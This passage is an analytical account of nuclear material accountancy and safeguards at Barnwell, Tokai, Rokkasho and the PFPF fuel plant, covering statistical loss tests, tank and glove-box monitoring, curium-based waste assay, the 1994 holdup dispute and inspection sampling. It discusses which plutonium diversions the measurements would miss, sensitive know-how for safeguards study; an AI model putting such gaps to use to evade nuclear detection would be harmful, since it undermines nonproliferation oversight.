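This is why Burr and colleagues rank Page's test on SITMUF values among the most versatile tests but say that no test can be the most powerful for every loss. The yearly total works best against a constant loss that starts with the first balance, while Page's test works best against one that starts at an unknown time, stays level for a while and then stops. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* finds that no procedure can give both the most sensitive and the most timely detection. Inspectors can run several tests at once, but the tests must then share the 5 percent allowance, which makes each one less sensitive.

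More frequent balances mainly help detect abrupt losses. Burr and colleagues note that if an operator closes the same balance more often and changes nothing else, the chance of detecting a protracted loss falls.

Gupta describes a workshop that compared eight basic tests, in several variants, on simulated data for its model plant. The results below are for a loss of about 30 kilograms (nearly four significant quantities) in a series of 35 balances. The larger flow errors are five and a half times the smaller ones.

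| Flow errors | Loss occurs in balances | Running total, tested every time | Running total, tested once at the end | Page's test | MUF residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 1 to 5 | 100% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller | 21 to 30 | 48% | 52% | 80% | 100% |
| Larger | 1 to 5 | 27% | 9% | 8% | 100% |
| Larger | 21 to 30 | 5% | 9% | 5% | 90% |

The false-alarm rate was 3 to 5 percent, so Page's test, which the workshop applied to raw balances, did little or no better than chance with the larger flow errors. The last column shows a test that Sellinschegg proposed in *A Statistic Sensitive to Deviations from the Zero-Loss Condition*. It uses MUF residuals, which are balances minus their forecasts and are much like SITMUF. The comparison is strong evidence for transforming the balances before testing them.

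However, it overstates the residual test's performance in one respect. This version of the test responded to changes in either direction, so it could raise an alarm when a loss stopped as well as when it started. A version that responded only to the start of a loss detected the early loss in the third row just 23 percent of the time, so most of the detections in that row came from the end of the diversion. The test would not detect a diversion that started with the first balance and never stopped.

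In another simulation, the plant ran for 21 periods without loss before 30 kilograms began to disappear. When the loss took 10 to 30 days, the residual test detected it more than 95 percent of the time. For losses spread over 40 to 200 days, the detection rate rose from about 25 percent with daily balances to 78 percent with a balance every ten days. The IAEA chose Rokkasho's interval because of the sampling system, but it may also be better than a daily interval for detecting slow losses.

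In 1995 Burr and five colleagues did a similar study for the planned Rokkasho reprocessing plant. They used the design's process flows to work out what each vessel would contain at each balance, calculated the covariance matrix from the expected measurement errors, and ran eight sequential tests against a range of losses. Like the workshop's study, theirs tested the statistics on nominal data.

Japan's Nuclear Material Control Center has built a simulator for a large MOX fuel fabrication plant. It calculates flows and inventories at each stage and adds measurement errors. In a running plant, powder also stays behind in the equipment, so each frequent balance includes holdup that a clean-out would have recovered. Nakahara, Kikuchi and colleagues describe the simulator and compare Page's test and several tests on MUF residuals with traditional tests on MUF. They expected residuals to be relatively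 sensitive, because subtracting the forecast removes unknown bias. This agrees with the workshop's result, but both come from simulations.

In *Advanced Reprocessing Plant Monitoring Systems*, Cipiti studied the benefit of better measurements by simulating the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium from a tank just before the input tank. The model compared the volume of liquid entering, leaving and remaining every four hours, with errors near 0.1 percent. A modified Page's test raised the alarm before half the plutonium was gone, whether the loss took 24 hours or 1,600. These balances covered only liquid volume, so they would not reveal the substitution of another liquid.

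When Cipiti instead simulated measuring the plutonium in the incoming fuel, with random and systematic errors of 5 percent each, only losses completed within about 8 hours could be detected. The limit rose to about 320 hours with errors of 1 percent each, and to about 640 hours with errors of 0.5 percent. Even with the smallest errors, 8 kilograms taken over a couple of months would go undetected.

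### The Barnwell removals

Staff at the Barnwell reprocessing plant physically removed uranium from the process to test whether the accounts would reveal the loss. The plant had never entered commercial service because the United States suspended commercial reprocessing in 1977. In 1980 its operator circulated natural uranium solution in a closed loop through the section built to purify plutonium. There were five runs of about a week each, and each began with 400 to 500 kilograms of uranium. *Demonstration of Near-Real-Time Accounting at the AGNS Barnwell Plant* (Cobb, Dayem and Baker, 1981) reports the analysis done at Los Alamos, which used data mostly from instruments installed for process control.

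The first two runs were for finding faults and establishing a baseline. In the third, staff made 17 abrupt removals of 0.25 to 5 kilograms and four slow ones lasting 16 hours each, and everyone knew the timing in advance. In the fourth, the accounting staff did not know the timing of three abrupt and two slow removals. The fifth, a demonstration for the US Department of Energy, had one abrupt and one slow removal.

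The limits were clearest in the third run, when staff removed 5.2, 2.6, 1.2, 0.65 and 0.26 kilograms in turn from one storage tank. Only the first two removals triggered alarms. The analysts overestimated these two losses, at 6.0 and 3.1 kilograms, because the plant's instruments and the chemical analysis of the removed solution gave different concentrations.

In the fourth run, both unannounced slow removals caused highly significant alarms in the running total for the columns. So did an unplanned third event, in which uranium escaped unmeasured into the waste. Because of trouble with a flowmeter in the fifth run, the analysts instead used the rate at which a feed tank emptied. They estimated a loss of 24 kilograms over about a day, and the operator's records later showed a loss of 21 kilograms.

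These results are good for instruments that nobody had chosen for accountancy. They also show that an alarm does not distinguish theft from waste, so someone has to investigate each one. The overlapping balances helped analysts do this by letting them draw a boundary around a single tank or a group of columns and see where the loss appeared.

The sensitivity was still modest. *Materials loss-detection sensitivities using process-grade measurements at AGNS BNFP* reports that Barnwell's accounts had an even chance of detecting a one-day loss of 4 to 18 kilograms of uranium, depending on the area, with a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent. The "protracted" losses tested at Barnwell lasted about a day. In the fourth run, staff removed half a kilogram an hour, more than 500 times the rate needed to divert 8 kilograms over a year. None of the five runs lasted long enough to test a loss that slow.

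### Experience at Tokai

Tokai's reprocessing plant has a long record of routine NRTA use, which Barnwell lacks. Ehinger and Johnson date the start to 1991. *Meeting timeliness requirements in reprocessing plants*, an IAEA paper, describes NRTA methods in use since late 1990, while Richet (2014), in *Near Real Time Accountancy at JNC-1*, gives 2000 for Tokai. The 2000 date is probably when new IAEA software arrived.

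The method gave inspectors an earlier evaluation of each monthly MUF, but its results needed regular interpretation and follow-up, and inspectors found the software hard to use. The lack of reliable error estimates from the operator was a more serious problem, because both the transformation and the alarm threshold depend on them. The operator also had to work out how much unmeasurable plutonium the equipment held under different operating conditions, and to collect figures from the whole flowing process at the cutoff time. Inspectors then had limited time to check these figures.

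The IAEA took years to improve its NRTA software. According to *25 years of NRTA as an IAEA Safeguards tool*, by Richet, Norman and colleagues, the first program was proprietary, its development stopped, and it became obsolete as computers changed. The agency decided in 1997 to replace it and did its own redesign for two Japanese MOX plants in 1999. Only then could it add calculations specific to Tokai, with covariance matrices that took account of how the operator had calibrated each vessel. Richet and colleagues write that NRTA reached the last of the four large plutonium plants at the Tokai site in 2014, and that the version for the Rokkasho reprocessing plant was still in development.

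## Unattended monitoring of flow at Rokkasho

Frequent material balances are worst at detecting slow losses. In *A consideration about Solution Monitoring application*, Kikuchi and Masuda expected near-real-time accountancy at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant to detect an abrupt loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium within a month, but doubted that it could detect a protracted one. They were probably too optimistic even about the abrupt loss, since a loss at the workshop's model plant had to be about 20 kilograms to be detected. They proposed monitoring the material as it flows through the plant, as well as calculating how much should be there.

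Unattended monitoring of flow became the "center piece" of safeguards at Rokkasho, according to *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010). More than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 cameras follow the material from the spent-fuel ponds to the store for finished MOX powder. Most run unattended, partly because Rokkasho is remote. The IAEA might have relied more on inspectors at a plant closer to Vienna. Safeguards at the plant began on 31 March 2006, according to *Safeguards Lessons Learned from the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2019), a paper from the operator and the French-owned company Orano.

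### Spent fuel, from the cask to the shear

Spent fuel arrives in shielded casks, which the operator unloads under water. A typical assembly from a pressurised-water reactor contains about 3.4 kilograms of plutonium, according to the reference figures used in *Application of Curium Measurements for Safeguarding at Reprocessing Plants* (Rinard and Menlove, 1996). Three assemblies therefore hold more than a significant quantity. At this stage inspectors check how many assemblies came in and whether the casks left empty.

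In the system that Ehinger and Johnson describe, each assembly moves through an unloading canal past two redundant sets of instruments, with eight neutron detectors and eight gamma detectors in total. Spent fuel emits both neutrons and gamma rays. Irradiated metal parts, such as the channel boxes that surround some assemblies, emit only gamma rays, so the two signals together distinguish fuel from these parts. Because the detectors stand at different points, the pattern of their signals shows whether the fuel is going in or out. Six underwater cameras show that the casks leave empty and that nobody has shielded the detectors, while twelve cameras on the walls above the ponds cover the stored fuel. The system checks every assembly, but only for gross defects, such as a dummy in place of the fuel, and it might not reveal the removal of a few rods.

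Instruments at many points in the plant combine images with radiation readings. Cameras record movement but not radiation (IAEA Bulletin, 2016), and a radiation detector alone would not record the serial number of a passing item.

Four units follow the assembly through openings in the cell walls on its way to the shear. Each has a camera, a neutron detector and an ionisation chamber. A radiation-hardened camera on each line covers the shear. Inspectors can read the assembly's serial number through two of the operator's cameras, although those images are not protected against tampering. They can then check which assemblies the operator cut, and when.

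This record covers part of the gap the material balance leaves upstream of the input tank. But the cameras and detectors track the fuel only as far as the shear, so they would not reveal a leak between the dissolver and the tank, like the one at Thorp.

### Dissolved fuel in the tanks

Once the fuel is in solution, inspectors follow it by pressure. Air bubbles slowly out of thin dip tubes that end at different depths in the tank. The pressure needed to push out the bubbles equals the pressure of the liquid at that depth, compared with the space above the liquid. Two tubes a known distance apart give the density, and the density converts the reading from the lower tube into a level:

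density = pressure difference ÷ (g × vertical distance between the tube ends)

level = pressure at the lower tube ÷ (g × density)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. If the tube ends are 25 centimetres apart and their readings differ by 3.43 kilopascals, the density is about 1.4 kilograms per litre. If the lower tube reads 27.4 kilopascals, the surface is 2 metres above that tube's end. A calibration curve for that tank converts the level into a volume.

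The IAEA has its own high-accuracy manometers on the 12 most important vessels. During commissioning at the plant, they measured volume to within 0.05 percent. If that error were systematic, it would amount to 4 kilograms of plutonium on a year's flow of 8 tonnes, or half a significant quantity. But that figure covers only the error in volume. Rinard and Menlove estimated the error in the plutonium mass in an input tank at 0.5 to 0.8 percent, at least ten times as large, so most of it must come from sampling and analysis. Better manometers therefore do little to reduce the error in the yearly balance. They are useful mainly because they make it harder to move solution without leaving a record.

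In another 80 vessels, inspectors rely on the operator's ordinary industrial instruments. A splitter in the cable sends a copy of each signal to the inspectors' cabinets and then to their computer. The extraction equipment also has neutron detectors. The operator favoured split signals because they were cheaper to install and maintain, but a falsified sensor would give both parties the same false reading. Even the IAEA's own manometers are connected to the operator's dip tubes, so the agency added devices that check the airflow in the input and output accountancy tanks. Protecting the shared signals from alteration in transit is a separate problem.

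All these readings depend on calibration. The IAEA picked just under 100 of the hundreds of vessels in the operator's control system as relevant to safeguards. It calculated its own calibration curves for the least important ones from the operator's data. Inspectors witnessed at least one calibration run for the more important vessels and three complete runs for the most important. In many cases the crews set up measuring vessels inside the cell and added known amounts of liquid directly to the tank. Those cells were to be sealed for operation, so later calibrations have to use pipes from accessible corridors, which are not always the pipes used the first time. The 0.05 percent may be hard to confirm again after years of corrosion and deposits.

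### How the software checks a transfer

At Tokai, inspectors judged graphs of the tank levels by experience, much as they had with Karlsruhe's paper charts. At Rokkasho, software makes the first comparison. Plenteda, Alessandrello and colleagues (2014), in *Hardware and Software Upgrade for the Solution Measurement and Monitor System*, describe a system that collects data from more than 90 vessels and extractors. The analysis goes like this:

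1. The software converts the readings into volumes, densities and flow rates.
2. It finds events in the data, such as a tank filling or emptying.
3. It compares each event with a reference pattern for that operation and raises an alarm if they differ. Its designers call this auto-correlation.
4. It calculates how much solution left the sending vessel and how much reached the receiving one, and compares the two. This is cross-correlation.

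Auto-correlation could flag a tank that empties in two steps instead of the usual one, or a level that falls slowly while the tank is supposed to be at rest. Cross-correlation tests the declared transfer. Suppose level readings show 1,000 litres leaving one tank but only 960 litres arriving in the next. The other 40 litres may still be in the pipe, an instrument may be wrong, or someone may have sent the solution elsewhere. The missing solution would contain 80 grams of plutonium at a concentration of 2 grams per litre, or 8 kilograms at 200 grams per litre.

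This check covers one transfer at a time, so unlike the yearly balance, it does not lose sensitivity as the plant's annual throughput grows. The same would be true in a fab, where wafers move between machines in batches and an inspector could compare what left one stage with what reached the next.

Slow diversion remains difficult to detect. Someone who took 22 grams of plutonium a day would need only about a tenth of a litre of the concentrated solution. An error of 0.05 percent on a 1,000-litre transfer is half a litre, so no single comparison would reveal the loss. Analysts would have to add up the differences over many transfers, and small calibration errors would add up too. But the thief would need a way to draw liquid from a shielded cell every day, so much depends on whether the pipes match the operator's declaration.

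The software, like the density-based balances at Thorp, could miss the substitution of another liquid. Sampling for marker elements partly addresses this weakness, but as of 2010, inspectors checked only one of them, neptunium, against the operator's declared flows.

Ehinger and Johnson call the software highly developed and say inspectors use it routinely. They don't give its false-alarm rate or its probability of detecting a diversion. Readers would need both figures to judge how well the software makes up for the weakness of the balances.

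### Powder in the glove boxes

Microwave heating converts the purified solution of plutonium and uranium into MOX powder. This happens in sealed glove boxes, where powder settles on equipment and the amount in each box is hard to measure by weighing. The operator and inspectors therefore use the Plutonium Inventory Measurement System, which has 142 neutron detectors mounted on the boxes. A computer uses the count rates from all the detectors and the isotopic composition of the feed solution to calculate how much plutonium each box contains.

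Inspectors compare the result with the operator's declared inventory at each interim check. Between checks they can follow the powder along the line, and at the yearly inventory the detectors show how much is left after the operator cleans out the boxes. During commissioning, engineers put known amounts of plutonium into the boxes and adjusted the calibration to match. This is good evidence that the system worked when it was new, but the readings later drifted.

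From 2009 to 2010, the count rate rose steadily by about 9 percent although the amount of plutonium in the boxes had not changed. To find out why, Marlow, Shimizu and colleagues measured powder samples from the glove boxes (*Investigation into Cause of Increasing Count Rate on PIMS at RRP (II)*, 2015). Moisture could explain the rise only if the powder contained about 7 percent water by weight and the water had accumulated at a constant rate. Fluorine could cause the same rise at only 200 parts per million, and the samples emitted gamma rays characteristic of fluorine that clean MOX did not.

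The fluorine came from PTFE (Teflon) in the packing of instruments in many of the boxes. Shimizu, Tamura and colleagues (2015), in *Investigation into Cause of Increasing Count Rate on PIMS at RRP(I)*, reproduced the effect by leaving MOX powder in contact with PTFE. That result and a gamma signature from the plant's own powder strongly support this explanation.

The system was vulnerable because it counts every neutron. As the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* explains, plutonium emits neutrons when its nuclei split spontaneously, but its alpha particles also release neutrons when they strike light elements such as oxygen and fluorine. Splitting often releases several neutrons at once, while those released by alpha particles arrive at random times. A coincidence counter uses this difference in timing to discount the neutrons that arrive at random. The total count includes them,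 and a 9 percent rise that nobody corrected could conceal the removal of about 8 percent of the plutonium. The operator noticed the drift because it was making no new powder at the time. The drift would probably have been harder to recognise in full production, when the contents of every box are changing.

Rokkasho uses coincidence counting where powder is held in temporary containers. On each of the two lines, 18 detectors around three storage pits measure the plutonium and show which positions hold a container.

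### Canisters and the sealed store

The operator packs finished powder into cans and puts three cans in a canister. Each canister first goes empty into a shielded measuring station, where a camera records its number and a load cell weighs it. After loading, it returns to the station, where the load cell weighs it again, a coincidence counter measures the plutonium, and three germanium detectors, one facing each can, check the isotopic composition the operator has declared. The counter has two rings of neutron detectors with different amounts of moderating material around them, so that it can correct for moisture in the powder.

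Ehinger and Johnson put the load cell's accuracy at better than 0.042 percent. They present this as a property of the instrument, whereas they say explicitly that the 0.05 percent for tank volumes was achieved in commissioning. A canister in which someone had replaced some of the plutonium oxide with uranium oxide could still weigh exactly the right amount, so the station also has to measure radiation.

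On the way from the station to the store, neutron detectors and eight cameras along two routes follow the transfer cart, so that nobody can exchange a measured canister for another. The store itself is under dual containment and surveillance, which means that two separate systems, working on different principles, each have to show that nothing has left:

- Two cameras cover the storage pits from above.
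- Neutron detectors cover the entrance hatch, the cart's unloading position and the personnel door. A metal seal closes the back door, and another camera records the number of each canister as it is unloaded.

Without such a system, inspectors would have to take canisters out and remeasure a selection at every check. This is slow and exposes workers to radiation, and it would add little if the canisters had not moved. If one system fails, a second preserves the continuity of knowledge during repairs, so the original measurement remains valid. With only one system, a camera failure would break that continuity, as happened at Fukushima.

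If each system failed in one month out of 50, both would fail in one month out of 2,500 if the failures were independent, but a long blackout could disable the cameras and the neutron detectors together, leaving only the metal seal on the back door. Dual surveillance also leaves any error in the first measurement uncorrected. It is designed to reduce or eliminate remeasurement, but no one has yet shown, over years of full production at the store, how often inspectors could skip it.

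The uranium product is monitored similarly, except that an inspector comes to weigh randomly selected bottles and measure their enrichment. Four cameras then cover the route to the storage bays, and inspectors seal each bay's transfer rail once the bay is full. The MOX canisters will go to J-MOX, where the IAEA also plans extensive unattended systems, according to Chew, Emmer and colleagues.

### Curium as a stand-in for plutonium

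Some plutonium leaves the process as waste, mostly in the chopped cladding (leached hulls) and in the high-level liquid that the plant turns into glass. *Applications of curium measurements for safeguarding at large-scale reprocessing plants*, a 1997 paper from Los Alamos, estimated that a plant of Rokkasho's size could leave 4 to 7 kilograms of plutonium a year in hulls and 4 to 22 kilograms in glass. An operator could hide a diversion by overstating the plutonium in waste, so inspectors need their own measurement.

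They cannot measure the plutonium directly. Its gamma rays disappear among those from fission products, and its neutrons among those from curium, a heavier element that forms in the reactor along with it. Rinard and Menlove give typical figures:

| | Drum of hulls | Canister of glass |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 8 g | 28 g |
| Curium | 0.015 g | 5 g |
| Neutrons per second from plutonium | 3,100 | 9,500 |
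| Neutrons per second from curium | 162,000 | 54 million |

The curium is easy to measure, and inspectors use it to infer the plutonium:

plutonium in the drum = curium in the drum × (plutonium ÷ curium in the dissolved fuel)

The on-site laboratory measures the ratio of plutonium to curium in a sample from the input tank. If the sample contains 500 grams of plutonium for every gram of curium, a drum with 0.015 grams of curium should hold 7.5 grams of plutonium. At Rokkasho, three neutron counters on each of the two hulls lines measure the curium. They are independent of the operator's system, which sends neutrons into the drum and counts the reactions they cause. Cameras and radiation detectors follow the drum from the filling station to the waste store.

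The calculation assumes that the fuel still sticking to the hulls has the same ratio as the fuel that dissolved. Rinard and Menlove estimated that the method could measure the plutonium in a batch of four drums to within 2.8 percent if shearing, dissolving and rinsing do not change the ratio. They said this assumption had yet to be proved. Thirteen years later, Ehinger and Johnson reported that specialists were still debating it.

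The share of curium rises steeply the longer fuel has been in a reactor. In one set of calculations, doubling the energy extracted from the fuel raised the ratio of curium to plutonium eighteenfold. The middle of a fuel assembly therefore has relatively more curium than the ends. If the residue came mainly from the ends, applying the average ratio would understate the plutonium. But a 20 percent error on the 7 kilograms of plutonium in hulls would be 1.4 kilograms a year, which is small compared with the error in the main balance.

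Glass needs a different plutonium-to-curium ratio, because the plant has removed nearly all the plutonium and left the curium behind. In Rinard and Menlove's figures, dissolved fuel has about 415 grams of plutonium for each gram of curium, and the glass only about 5.5. The laboratory therefore has to analyse the waste before it enters the melter. The finished canister then passes detectors containing uranium-235, which respond mainly to slow neutrons, and uranium-238, which respond to fast ones. Water slows neutrons down, so the ratio of the two signals shows whether the canister holds glass or an aqueous solution. The detectors are positioned to show whether the canister is full, and cameras along the route ensure that the operator does not submit the same one twice.

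This check matters because it is the last one before the IAEA accepts that the plutonium in the glass is practically irretrievable and ends safeguards on it. Ehinger and Johnson don't report how accurate the measurement was during commissioning. Trouble in the vitrification plant also contributed to Rokkasho's delays, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator confirms safety of Japanese reprocessing plant*.

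The curium method can miss a diversion of plutonium, even with better detectors. Rinard and Menlove concluded that if someone removed both the curium and the plutonium from the liquid waste and put the same amount of curium into the glass, no passive neutron measurement would show the difference. They considered the best defence to be a thorough knowledge of what the plant can do, since this diversion requires a way to separate the two elements.

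Lightly contaminated waste is measured more roughly. For crates that contain curium, the operator supplies a ratio established during commissioning for the building the waste came from. Waste from the powder line has no fission products to mask the plutonium's gamma rays, so an inspector can measure a drum directly in about 15 minutes, with an expected detection limit below 1 gram.

### Review, repairs and late software

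Because Johnson had a role in the project, her and Ehinger's account of its failures is more credible than an outsider's would be. One of their main regrets is the number of cameras. The cameras take still pictures instead of continuous film, and software selects the ones that show movement, but an inspector still has to decide whether each movement matches the declared operations. If 70 cameras each took a picture every ten minutes (an invented interval), they would produce about 10,000 pictures a day. Ehinger and Johnson write that reviewing the pictures takes a great deal of time even with improved software, and that in many difficult areas the designers installed cameras when they might have developed something more automatic.

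Maintenance was another problem. The IAEA's technicians are in Vienna, so inspectors at Rokkasho have to diagnose and repair much of the equipment themselves. Johnson and Ehinger recommended instruments that report their own faults in detail and have parts an inspector can swap on the spot. They also pointed out that unattended equipment is meant to reduce the time inspectors spend at the plant, which it can't do if it needs constant attention.

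Monitoring electronics at Rokkasho have become obsolete before the plant, which was supposed to open decades ago, has entered commercial production. The glove-box detectors depend on 30 electronic hubs, which supply power and collect the data. The operator imported the equipment in 2000. Tamura and Sampei's *An improvement of maintainability and reliability for Safeguards equipment in RRP* reports that spare parts were no longer made and that finding a fault could take a long time. The operator planned to install redesigned hubs with self-diagnosis by 2020. The tank monitors also needed work. In 2014 Plenteda and colleagues reported new hardware and software for the 12 key vessels, with more redundancy and a portable system for calibrating the manometers in place.

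The most avoidable mistake was that the IAEA started much too late on the software for combining the data. The software had to collect the instruments' data, the laboratory results and the operator's declarations, flag discrepancies and report equipment faults, without any physical connection to the systems that run the plant. By the time work began, the operator had already decided how to format and transmit its declarations, and both had to change at considerable cost. For future plants, Johnson and Ehinger recommend specifying the data systems of the operator, the state and the IAEA together at the design stage.

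## Fuel fabrication, where powder becomes countable items

At J-MOX, machines will press the reprocessing plant's MOX powder into pellets and seal them in fuel rods. Inspectors can then go back to identifying and counting objects, as they do at a reactor. J-MOX has not started up, so the operating experience comes from the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility (PFPF) at Tokai, which has made fuel since about 1988, mainly for two experimental fast reactors, Monju and Joyo.

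Sources give different capacities for PFPF. *Integrated Safeguards (IS) for MOX Fuel Facilities*, a presentation by the plant's operator (Asano, Takahashi and colleagues), gives up to 5 tonnes of MOX a year. *Advanced Safeguards Approaches for New TRU Fuel Fabrication Facilities* (Durst, Ehinger and colleagues, 2007) gives about 40 tonnes, most of it on a line for other types of reactor. The operator's figure is probably right, since *Achievement of safeguards development at the plutonium fuel production facility* also gives 5 tonnes. J-MOX's design capacity of 130 tonnes would then be 26 times PFPF's.

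### Along the line

Powder arrives in canisters that hold up to four cans each. The operator weighs and assays every canister and stores it in a vault until production. According to Durst and colleagues, machines in sealed glove boxes then blend the powder with depleted uranium to lower the plutonium content to the level the customer ordered. At PFPF, that content has ranged from 2 to 30 percent. J-MOX will start with powder that is half plutonium and dilute it to between 2 and 16 percent.

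Presses turn the blend into soft pellets, a furnace hardens them into ceramic, and a grinder trims them to size. The pellets sit in trays called boats until another machine stacks them in metal tubes, fills the tubes with helium and welds the ends shut. After quality checks, the finished rods go into storage, and the operator later bundles them into assemblies.

A canister is an item with a number, a weight and a plutonium content that inspectors can check. It stops being an item when it is opened and its powder is mixed with uranium and powder from other canisters. From the blender to the grinder, inspectors again depend on measurements and a material balance. Pellets can in principle be counted, but a pellet for the Monju reactor is only about 5 millimetres wide and 9 long, with roughly half a gram of plutonium. It makes more sense to treat the boat, the tray that holds the pellets, as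 the item and measure all its contents at once.

Welding the rod shut is the decisive step, because nobody can change the contents afterwards without cutting the rod open. One good measurement, tied to the rod's serial number, therefore stays valid for as long as the rod is intact. Counting rods would not be enough on its own, because a rod full of uranium pellets looks the same from outside as one filled with something else.

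The size of the item also affects how someone would divert plutonium. According to Asano and colleagues, a Monju assembly has 169 rods and contains 7 or 9 kilograms of plutonium, depending on its position in the core. At 9 kilograms per assembly, a significant quantity is one assembly, about 150 rods, or roughly 15,000 to 20,000 pellets. A diverter who took whole assemblies would have to hide the loss of only one, although a missing assembly is easy to notice.

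Turning the powder into fuel does not make the plutonium much safer. Fresh MOX fuel lacks the intense radiation of spent fuel, and Kuperman and colleagues describe the chemistry for extracting the plutonium as relatively straightforward. The one-month detection goal therefore still applies to fuel at the shipping dock.

### Assaying canisters, glove boxes and assemblies

Most of PFPF's instruments combine two measurements. A neutron coincidence counter responds mainly to plutonium-240 and, to a lesser extent, to two other isotopes. Analysts express its signal as an effective mass, meaning the amount of plutonium-240 that would produce the same signal. A gamma-ray detector shows the proportions of the isotopes, and from these analysts calculate what fraction of the plutonium the effective mass represents:

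total plutonium = effective plutonium-240 mass ÷ effective plutonium-240 fraction

If the counter finds 500 grams and the fraction is 25 percent, the container holds 2 kilograms of plutonium. The method suits MOX because reprocessing has removed the fission products. It requires a counter calibrated for the container's shape.

At PFPF the canister counter is part of the automated transfer system and measures each canister just before it enters or leaves the feed store. A motion sensor records the direction of travel, and a camera records the canister's number, so an inspector does not have to be there. Anyone swapping a canister would have to reproduce both its number and its neutron signal. The operator upgraded this system to remote monitoring in 2005.

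Other instruments assay material in a dedicated glove box, then the rods, then the finished assemblies. An assembly is too long to fit inside a compact counter, so inspectors measure the plutonium per unit length in one section and multiply by the active length, the part of the assembly that contains fuel.

The powder left behind in the glove boxes is much harder to measure. Abedin-Zadeh, Miller and colleagues (1990) developed a system for this, described in *HOLDUP COUNTERS FOR THE PLUTONIUM FUEL PRODUCTION FACILITY*. A pair of polyethylene slabs containing helium-3 neutron detectors stands on either side of a glove box, and a portable lifter moves the slabs to map the whole box. But dust can settle anywhere in a box, so the measurement lacks the calibrated geometry that makes the canister assay accurate.

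### The 70 kilograms at Tokai

Powder began to accumulate in PFPF's glove boxes soon after the plant opened. In response, the operator at the time, the Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), worked with Los Alamos to develop the holdup counters. Lyman puts the material unaccounted for at about 69 kilograms of plutonium by 1994, or between eight and nine significant quantities. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the glove boxes, remove the powder and analyse it chemically, but PNC resisted.

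The Nuclear Control Institute, which had published Miller's paper, made the dispute public in May 1994. It asked the US State Department to press for the plant's closure over plutonium "enough for nine atomic bombs", as The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* put it. According to Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), Japanese officials replied that the plutonium had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes, that they had known of the problem since 1988, and that the amount had risen sharply in the past year. PNC had expected about 1.5 kilograms in each box, but three of them held 43 kilograms between them. If the other 14 held the remaining 27 kilograms or so, they averaged just under 2 kilograms each, fairly close to what PNC had expected.

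The IAEA publicly sided with Japan. It said in a press release of 25 May that the material was under full safeguards and had never been missing, according to a British government written answer (Hansard, 1994). The episode was awkward for the agency because it was then in a confrontation with North Korea over a smaller suspected quantity of plutonium. In an interview that the IAEA (1994) circulated, a North Korean spokesman called the press release proof of the agency's partiality.

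The IAEA was probably right about where the plutonium was, but its instruments were not accurate enough to confirm this to its own standard. The official error of the holdup counters was 10 percent, and some engineers put it at 15. On 69 kilograms, that is an error of 7 to 10 kilograms, about one significant quantity. Under the 3.3-sigma rule, the counters would have needed an error of no more than about 3.5 percent to reliably detect a loss of 8 kilograms. The IAEA wanted to open the boxes, which suggests that its inspectors understood this.

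After the publicity, PNC agreed to shut the plant down, recover the powder, and install better counters and new glove boxes that would trap less powder. This cost $100 million. In November 1996 PNC announced that the unexplained amount was below 10 kilograms. The recovery is the best evidence that most of the plutonium had been in the boxes, although a remainder just under 10 kilograms could still include a significant quantity.

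Durst and colleagues think PFPF may have been the first plutonium plant designed with safeguards in mind. Its designers planned where to put the detectors but misjudged how the powder would behave. If they had tested the machinery with real powder for long enough, they might have found the three bad boxes before the plant depended on them.

Scrap caused a similar dispute at Tokai. In the mid-1990s, press reports put the plutonium in rejected and leftover fuel material at 100 to 150 kilograms, some of it contaminated with moisture or light elements that produce extra neutrons. Lyman reports measurement errors of 10 to 50 percent for such scrap, against an international standard of 4 percent. With a 10 percent error, the smallest reliably detectable loss from 150 kilograms is about 49 kilograms, or six significant quantities. The IAEA wanted the operator to purify the scrap so that a small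 sample would represent the whole batch, and in 1998 it announced a five-year programme to do this.

Holdup continued to appear in Japan's accounts. CNIC lists 11.8 kilograms of plutonium as unaccounted for in 2004 and says most of it had stuck to equipment in fuel-fabrication glove boxes. The stuck plutonium was added to the accounts once suitable instruments were available to measure it.

### How many items to check

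Before each monthly inspection at PFPF, the operator stopped the line, packed the loose material into containers and moved them to intermediate stores. Only holdup stayed in the glove boxes. For two days, most of the plant's material was in countable items, so inspectors could check a random sample instead of everything.

Suppose the operator has falsified d of the N items, and inspectors measure n of them at random. Each falsified item has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping, so the chance that all d escape is about (1 − n/N) raised to the power d. Setting this equal to b, the probability of a miss that inspectors are willing to accept, gives the sample size:

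n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

For 10,000 items and a 5 percent chance of a miss, the formula gives:

| Falsified items | Items to check |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 100 | 295 |
| 1,000 | 30 |

The result errs slightly on the safe side for more than one falsified item, because inspectors never pick the same item twice.

Inspectors can get d by dividing the significant quantity by the plutonium in one item. For rods of the richer Monju fuel, d is about 150, so inspectors would check 198 of 10,000 rods. For assemblies of the same fuel, d is 1, so they would have to check nearly every assembly.

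Sampling also becomes harder as a plant grows. If there are ten times as many rods and the significant quantity stays the same, inspectors have to check ten times as many. They can handle the larger number by doing more work, but more work can't make up for the systematic error in a yearly balance. The same sampling formula would apply to finished chips in a warehouse.

A diverter could also take a little from many items. Removing a tenth of the plutonium from each of 1,500 rods yields the same 8 kilograms. A random sample of 20 rods would very probably include one of them, but the instrument must then be able to detect a 10 percent shortfall. If the diverter takes 2 percent from each of 7,500 rods, measuring four rods is enough to make finding one likely, but the measurements must be accurate to well under 2 percent. The IAEA calls these cases, from largest to smallest, gross, partial and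 bias defects. It therefore checks many items with quick instruments and a few with slow, accurate ones.

According to Asano and colleagues, the accepted chance that non-destructive measurements at PFPF would miss falsified rods was 80 percent at a monthly check and 10 percent at the yearly inventory. For the 10,000 Monju rods, that means checking 15 rods each month and 152 at the yearly inventory. If the falsified rods stayed in place all year and each sample was independent, the eleven monthly checks would have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one. But the IAEA's goal was to detect the loss within a month, and a single monthly check had only a 20 percent chance of doing so. Cameras, seals and the unattended counters had to make up much of the difference. The operator planned to replace the monthly checks with random inspections, which would let the line keep running.

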